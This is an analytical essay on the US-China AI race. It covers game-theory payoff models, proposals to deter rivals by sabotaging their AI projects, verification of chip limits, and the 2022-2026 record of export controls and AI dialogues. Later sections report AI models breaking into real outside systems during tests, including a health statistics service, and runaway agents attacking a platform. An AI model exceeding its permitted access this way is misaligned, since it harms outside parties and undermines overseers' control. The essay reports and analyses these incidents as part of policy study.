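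By early 2025, Chinese AI models had nearly caught up with American ones. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites Stanford University figures in which the performance gap fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Abiri infers that a lead gained by abandoning safety rules would disappear within months. But the figures cover only public models, so the gap could be larger for unreleased systems.

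How much a lead of a few months would help a state seeking world domination depends on the pace of AI progress. If AI began to speed up its own development tenfold, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. AI coding agents already do crucial work in building new AI systems, and *Triple Risk* suggests that this may be an early stage of such an acceleration. It also mentions the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

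A rival can also catch up by theft. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand the best-resourced governments, and they reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers.

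Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state leading the race to advanced AI faces a dilemma. If spies can steal its work, its lead will not last. If they cannot, a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before the project is finished. A state that moved fast enough to escape both dangers would have little time to test its system and might not be able to control it.

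In Kreps and colleagues' book, contributors disagree about whether rapid AI development is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks haste makes companies and states neglect safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a state trying to win has good reason to avoid.

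### A race in numbers

Suppose Arvia and Belmar can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. A sole winner gets 100 and the loser gets −50. If both hold back, each gets 40 from slower progress. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and an average payoff of 25. Any race carries a chance *r* of a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, that lowers each side's payoff by a further 1,000.

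| What happens | Arvia's payoff before risk | With *r* at 2% | With *r* at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Arvia races | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both race | 25 | 5 | −75 |
| Only Belmar races | −50 | −70 | −150 |

When *r* is 2 per cent, Arvia does better by racing, whatever Belmar does. It gets 80 instead of 40 if Belmar holds back, and 5 instead of −70 if Belmar races. Belmar faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 5, although each would get 40 if both held back.

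When *r* is 10 per cent, racing against a restrained Belmar brings Arvia 0 and holding back brings 40, so restraint is now the best reply to restraint. But racing is still the best reply to racing, because −75 is better than −150. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and some authors call it a trust dilemma. The game becomes a stag hunt when *r* passes 6 per cent, where 100 − 1,000*r* equals 40.

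The loser's payoff of −50 does not affect where the switch comes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post with a similar model, makes the same point against the claim that fear of losing forces states to race. In that model, the switch comes at a 10 per cent chance of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

The loser's payoff still matters, because it affects how sure Arvia must be that Belmar will hold back. At a 10 per cent risk, Arvia should hold back only if it is more than 65 per cent sure that Belmar will too. If the loser got −200 instead of −50, Arvia would need to be 79 per cent sure. With the original payoffs, the required confidence falls from 88 per cent when the risk, *r*, is 7 per cent to 35 per cent when it is 20 per cent.

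Nobody can observe *r*, so governments have to act on what they believe about it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent, while 38 to 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes about as bad as extinction. These estimates are not specifically about races, and the 1,000 in the example is invented. But the estimates fall on both sides of 6 per cent, so two well-informed governments could believe that they are playing different games.

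If Arvia puts *r* at 10 per cent and Belmar puts it at 2 per cent, Belmar will race whatever Arvia does. Arvia, if it knows this, will race too. Both may also race when each privately believes *r* is 10 per cent. If Arvia thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Belmar believes 2 per cent, it can be at most 60 per cent sure that Belmar will hold back, which is too low for Arvia to hold back itself. Belmar may reason in the same way about Arvia. A public warning that each government knows the other has taken seriously could therefore do more to prevent a race than a better secret estimate.

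So far, both states have cared only about their own payoffs. Restraint is harder if they also care about relative gains, as in Grieco's formula. A sole winner finishes 150 ahead of its rival, and a disaster that hurts both equally does not narrow that gap. If Arvia gives the gap a weight of *k*, it switches from racing to restraint when the risk of disaster reaches 6 per cent plus 15 percentage points for each unit of *k*. That threshold is 13.5 per cent when *k* is 0.5 and 21 per cent when *k* is 1. A government that sees the contest as purely zero-sum would race at almost any risk.

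### Where the published models differ

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general condition for the switch. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where A goes to the winner and B to the loser, x is a cautious state's chance of beating one that races, and c is the cost that haste imposes on both. With the numbers above, x is 0 and the left side is 75, so the switch would come at 7.5 per cent. It comes at 6 per cent in the example because joint restraint is worth 15 more than an even chance of victory. If a cautious Arvia still had a 30 per cent chance of winning, the switch in the example would fall to 1.5 per cent. Restraint is thus easier when haste brings little advantage, or when the loser soon gets the same abilities as the winner.

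Abraham and colleagues also let the two states choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to race later if the other races now. These threats weaken as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish the other state. Abraham and colleagues assume that both states perceive the same risk, so their model leaves out the problem of guessing what the other believes. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could also create conditions for cooperation.

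Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states know this. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating, because rivals would have reason to attack, a sudden leap in ability would be hard to control, and whoever commanded the AI could overthrow the government at home. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. A state would then hold back even if it saw only a 12 per cent chance that its rival would do the same. But they also say that realist states regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, and in their numbers it is only 1 point worse than a joint race. If it were worth −20, a state would need to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

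Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less convinced that the winner would dominate. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states show restraint, 2 if both race and 0 if it is left behind. They then reduce the payoff for joint racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt the winner's advantage. A state now does equally well with either choice if its rival shows restraint, but still does better by racing if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. This is because they subtract the dangers only when both states race. If a lone racer also faced those dangers, as in the example of Arvia and Belmar, a state would do better to show restraint when its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state can influence its rival's choice, since racing may convince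 the rival that it has to race too.

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium would serve each state's own interest. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a winner that paused has none. For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, their formulas give three results:

- Both race if a disaster would cost less than about 1.6 times what a safe victory is worth.
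- They are in a stag hunt if it would cost between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as much.
- Both pause, whatever the other does, if it would cost more than that.

Here, a state's best response can be to pause even if its rival races, because a cautious state still has some chance of winning safely. A cautious state has no such chance in the example of Arvia and Belmar.

When one state is ahead, the model has another possible outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. This fits the fear in Washington that American restraint would let China overtake. But the model's "pause" is a weak moratorium, because one state still builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence is Western polls, expert statements and summits from 2023 to 2025. It also includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety,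 which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

*Triple Risk* has no formal model and assumes less about what states want. It casts doubt on whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and warns that American talk of a race could start one. No state wants its rival to lose control of AI, so the paper recommends sharing safety research, just as the United States once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

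In the payoff example, research that cut *r* from 10 to 2 per cent would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would gain if both were going to race anyway, getting 5 instead of −75, but could lose if both were going to hold back, getting 5 instead of 40. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues with a similar result, in which investment in safety can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

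### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states rely on threats instead of trust. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort. No state would try, because it would expect this response. The authors call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

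In the payoff example, the threat of sabotage could deter racing even when *r* is only 2 per cent. Suppose that a lone racer gets 80 if it escapes sabotage and nothing if it does not. Holding back is worth 40, so it is the better choice whenever sabotage would succeed more than half the time. States would then hold back for a realist reason, since each would be relying on its own ability to attack.

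Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study but see several ways it could fail. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let states build advanced AI without huge data centres, so sabotage could delay it but not prevent it. If defences against hackers and saboteurs improved, states could carry out the threat only with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. The threat also deters only a rival that already believes in it. And states might build AI designed to overpower an adversary, and such AI could be harder to control.

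*Triple Risk* says it is hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war to stop activity that looks harmless, but notes that the United States took such a risk over Cuba in 1962. Mueller adds that victims may not be able to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes it harder to deter attacks by threatening retaliation.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient, whether or not it wins the race. This could also make restraint easier. In the example, when the risk is 10 per cent, Arvia needs to be 65 per cent sure of Belmar. If the loser got 0 instead of −50, 56 per cent would be enough.

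### What outsiders could check

Katzke and Futerman agree with Vaynman and Volpe that AI in general would be very hard to limit. But they argue that a treaty could be confined to the largest projects, which need enormous data centres and are not yet part of the wider economy.

| What a treaty might limit | What outsiders can check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellites can see large sites and their power and cooling equipment | Smaller sites that work together |
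| Chips | Few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count them there | Chips already sold, smuggled or in storage |
| Training runs | The number of chips and the power supply limit how large a run can be | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Methods and finished models | Very little | New algorithms and copied files |

A hundred thousand advanced chips use well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so a state could not easily hide them at a single site. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Companies could keep records for auditors, and engineers could build chips that report on their own use, but no international treaty yet requires either. Inspectors inside a data centre might also see military work, another case of the transparency-security trade-off. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping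 the largest training sites separate from military computers to reduce this problem.

Even imperfect inspection can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose Arvia begins 50 per cent sure that Belmar is holding back, and that inspectors would catch a racing Belmar 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, Arvia can be 77 per cent sure, which is enough for restraint when the risk is 10 per cent. If they would catch Belmar only 30 per cent of the time, Arvia would be only 59 per cent sure and should still race. The inspectors must also find the evidence before the race is over, so a visit every six months would be little use if a project could succeed in three months.

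Limits based on counting chips would weaken over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe now propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards for telling military AI from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks that outsiders can check. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. The cartel would have less to offer a government that wanted to hide its military AI.

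### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop much of it, and that it is hard to detect and changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ, by showing that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

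Control of materials is one such policy. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and physics limits how far the minimum amount can fall. But the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, and a thief can copy a finished model, which isn't possible with a warhead.

Deterrence also differs. Two nuclear powers can deter each other because both already have the weapon. If superintelligence gave its first owner control over everyone else, a rival would have to act before anyone had built it, and on much less certain evidence.

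Shared risk may make agreement on AI easier than it was on nuclear weapons. A new warhead mainly threatens the other side, but AI that escapes control threatens its builder too. The closest nuclear parallel is the fear, before the first test in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so governments have more room to disagree about the danger.

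Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would require.

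## What the United States and China have done about AI

Until October 2022, American companies could sell Chinese customers almost any chip that an AI developer might want, so that month is a convenient baseline for judging whether the United States and China have since moved towards realist behaviour over AI. The table sorts their main dealings by the five signs of realist behaviour. It has no entry for preventive action because there is no public evidence that either government has used force or sabotage against the other's AI projects.

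| Date | Step | Sign | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, October 2023 | The United States bans sales of advanced AI chips to China, then closes gaps in the ban | Arms and technology | Towards realism |
| May and November 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva; the leaders endorse human control of nuclear weapons | Institutions | Away from realism |
| April and October 2025 | China restricts exports of rare earths | Arms and technology | Towards realism |
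| October 2025 | Each side suspends its newest restrictions for a year | Deals | Away from realism |
| December 2025 | The United States allows sales of a better chip, the H200 | Arms and technology | Away from realism |
| May and September 2026 | The leaders agree on an AI dialogue, then on a channel for incidents | Institutions | Away from realism, so far on paper |
| September 2026 | American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying models | None clearly | Unclear |
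| 16–19 November 2026 | The United States restricts remote access to chips | Arms and technology | Towards realism |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump says that he and Xi favour "minimum guardrails" | None yet | Unclear |

### Chips and rare earths

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in computer chips, but would keep "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Officials justified the rule by the danger that China's military would use the chips. But refusing to trade is zero-sum conduct if the aim is to prevent a rival from gaining, and Sullivan came close to giving that reason. A breakthrough in AI did not prompt the change, since OpenAI released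 ChatGPT almost eight weeks after the rule.

The American chipmaker Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that the rule still allowed. Washington banned those too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, but agreed in July to let Nvidia sell it and soon asked for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent.

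A government that cared overwhelmingly about the gap would not have sold its rival a better chip for a share of the revenue. In Grieco's formula, Washington's *k* seems to have risen sharply in 2022 and fallen in 2025, although China's economy and army did not shrink in between. A new president and a chipmaker's lobbying explain the fall better than the balance of power does. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security risks. This left Chinese developers with less computing power but made the country less dependent on a supplier that might cut it off, as a realist would advise.

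The latest US restriction concerns the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had been renting in overseas data centres. Washington announced tighter limits on 16 November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected to wait a year or more between major models, twice as long as now, if it lost access to overseas chips entirely.

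China has a similar hold over the United States through rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. It refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. The following month Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets.

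That September the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded on 9 October with much wider export controls, which applied even to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Chinese officials would review exports for use in advanced chips or in AI with military potential case by case. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest rules for a year.

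This was cooperation in Keohane's sense, because both governments adjusted their policies. But each gave up only the controls it had just added, and did so because the other could hurt it. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Financial News (2026) reported no specific agreement on rare earths, only a line in the White House's account that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages. In September the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and the two leaders extended their trade truce by just two months. The dispute was still unresolved after they met in Shenzhen.

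### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The method, called distillation, trains a model on a stronger model's answers. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the Americans.

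The accusation is against companies, so it cannot show what the Chinese government ordered. It does show a limit of the chip controls, because a company short of chips can skip some of the work of developing a model by learning from a rival's. One American official told Reuters that this practice, called distillation, was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Washington has reason to restrict Chinese access to American models as well as chips, and American companies have reason to publish less about how their models work.

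### Talks from Geneva to Washington

The first official AI dialogue between the two countries grew out of a meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, as an article from Fudan University recounts. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, but China had previously avoided it. Nobody can verify the promise, however, and the agreement was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since neither government is likely to have wanted a computer to launch its missiles.

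The talks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. According to aisafetychina's newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May and said that the two countries, as major AI powers, should promote the technology's development and governance together.

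The governments described the rest of the Beijing summit quite differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, finds that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". It lets both leaders claim success, but either could later accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other did not think it had made.

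China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade talks in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led those talks. Putting AI and tariffs on the same agenda lets each side trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. It also makes AI talks easy to suspend over another dispute, as China suspended nuclear talks over American arms for Taiwan.

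Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments published their accounts of the visit on 25 and 26 September. The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

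The two texts also use different names for AI. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text used "AI". The difference may be only a matter of taste, but someone will have to decide whether an "SI incident" can involve an ordinary AI model.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also reports that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter for AI too, because soldiers will probably be the first to see an AI weapon malfunction.

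### A hotline without instructions

The AI channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War's "red telephone", but so far it is much vaguer. The hotline agreement of 1963 specified the cable route, a backup radio link and each side's duty to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

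Neither the United States nor China has said publicly who staffs their AI incident channel, what triggers an alert or what the recipient should do. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that no trigger had been made public. That was still true on 17 November, when EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reviewed the public statements. The closest thing to a threshold is an American proposal from before the Washington summit. It covered AI incidents that count as threats to national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

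Suppose an American company's model escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses, and a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But Washington could send that message only after the company had noticed and reported the escape. The warning would also reveal to China something about what the model can do. And Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to send the same message. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

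Nothing published so far would oblige Washington to tell China about an AI incident in a third country. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models had entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation, though it found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. China might want to know about such an incident because the same model could get into Chinese systems.

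A communication channel is also useless if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

It is also unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, but no date, list of participants or result for a separate round seems to have become public by early December. The two governments may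 count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". According to BigGo Finance, he told other leaders at the summit the same day, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI". The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are weak enough, and they do not show that either government will build anything differently.

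The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement between the presidents, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes much further than the nuclear statement of 2024. Taken literally, the agreement would affect weapons already in service, since some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. But neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Both governments had also declined to sign a set of principles on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, although 35 other countries signed.

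### Summits, safety institutes and the United Nations

In larger forums, the United States and China have often taken different sides.

| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Founding member | Not a member |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused to sign | Signed |
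| UN vote on its scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States announced a government institute to test models at about the same time. Biden had issued a domestic order on AI safety two days before the summit opened, though the summit may have given Washington a deadline. Britain, which started the summits, also refused to sign in Paris. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, but the American delegate there, Michael Kratsios, still rejected global governance of AI. The two powers' signatures therefore show mainly that the declaration required little of them.

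The safety institutes produced more practical work. The American and British institutes jointly tested some models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but the companies had volunteered, and there is no sign that a government delayed a model because of the network. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which had been founded partly for international cooperation. By that September the renamed office was also serving the competition with China, publishing an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

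China's response is a more plausible example of institutions influencing a state. In February 2025, several Chinese research bodies presented a joint association in Paris as their counterpart to the foreign institutes. China might have organised this work anyway, but the form it chose suggests that it wanted a body that could represent it in talks with the network.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When it appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and two abstained. American diplomats said the UN was exceeding its mandate. Neither body can bind a state, and Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of working by consensus pushes texts towards whatever the least willing member will accept. The panel might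 still give governments a common estimate of the danger, which would help if they are unsure whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But no great power is yet known to have changed a decision because of the panel.

China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, in July 2025. On 17 July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. Asia Times (2026) reports a claim by Chinese state media and commentators that the Trump administration sought AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after those partnerships. Trump had already agreed to a dialogue in May, before the partnerships were formed, so the claim is weak evidence that a rival institution changed an American decision.

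Britain made the newest proposal on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Washington and Beijing have already endorsed human oversight in some form, so they might agree to that part without changing much. Independent checks would be a bigger commitment. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all, according to Stan, and Kratsios said after the Washington summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

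### Did the incidents of 2026 bring the talks about?

Events in 2026 test the claim that emergencies make great powers cooperate. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases between 30 July and 9 September. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. By the end of September, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The break-ins were emergencies rather than crises between the two powers, since neither government feared war over them.

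The United States and China had decided to talk before Anthropic's first disclosure, although the order of events suggests that the incidents led to the talks. Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May. On 21 July, nine days before the disclosure, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were already planning the meeting. The formal channel for communicating about AI may not have been a response to the incidents either. Fudan University's article, written before Trump's trip to Beijing, mentions a hope, apparently on the American side, of setting one up.

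A different danger, cyberattacks using AI, seems to have mattered in the spring. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published the day before the two presidents met, argued that talks could succeed this time. New American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks. So the agreement followed a change in what AI could do, but no disaster had yet happened.

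The incidents probably influenced what the governments discussed. After the September talks, Bessent said he wanted a common view of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and hostile non-state groups. In the same interview, which Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* summarises, he brought up an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But he blamed OpenAI's management for it and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. On that view, the United States can deal with runaway agents by holding their makers responsible at home, and it hardly needs a treaty with China.

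Trump drew no larger conclusion from the incidents either. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). If emergencies made states care less about relative gains, the effect should have been visible at this meeting, two weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure.

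This record fits part of the argument in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht. Leicht thinks that comprehensive rules made in advance will fail because governments will keep changing their minds about AI during negotiations. Each time a government notices a new use or danger, it will reopen the compromises its officials made earlier. He expects heads of government to make narrow deals instead, in a hurry, once something has gone wrong. As he expected, the agreements of 2026 were narrow, were made by leaders and contain nothing binding. But they came before any great harm, which he did not expect.

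The events of 2026 are too little evidence to refute the view, shared by Chatham House, that only an emergency will produce binding rules. That year's incidents did little damage, and a worse one might have had a different effect. But the United States and China did not need these incidents to hold talks, and the incidents were not enough to bring about limits.

### Restraint or cheap talk

The hopeful reading is that the two governments have begun to build a working relationship on AI. After two years without official AI talks, they now have a dialogue, a planned channel and regular meetings between leaders. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make stability more durable. An exchange of testing methods would go beyond talk, because each side would reveal something about how it finds dangerous abilities.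 US-Soviet arms control also began with modest steps such as the hotline.

The sceptical reading is that neither side has sacrificed anything. No government has delayed a model, opened a data centre to inspectors or given up a weapon. Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week that it praised cooperation. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily (2026) complained that the Americans called for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Beijing's enthusiasm also has limits. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which does not commit it to slowing down.

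A promise that requires no sacrifice can reveal little about a government's intentions. In a hypothetical case, an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government means to show restraint. If a restrained government would certainly agree to a vague dialogue and an unrestrained one would agree 80 per cent of the time, its agreement raises that chance only to about 35 per cent. If a restrained government would warn its rival of a dangerous accident the rival had not noticed 60 per cent of the time, and an unrestrained one would do so 10 per cent of the time, a warning raises the chance from 30 to 72 per cent.

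The events of November 2026 closely resemble the invented case of Arvia's machine-tool ban and hotline, and the history of the measures again helps to interpret them. The chip ban is four years old and the new rule extends it to rented chips, so Washington has moved further from the 2022 baseline on technology, despite the sales it allowed in 2025. The incident channel does not replace a better arrangement that the two governments had just ended, so they have moved towards cooperation on institutions. The two movements concern different things, since an incident channel could prevent a war over an accident while both countries build more powerful AI as fast as they can.
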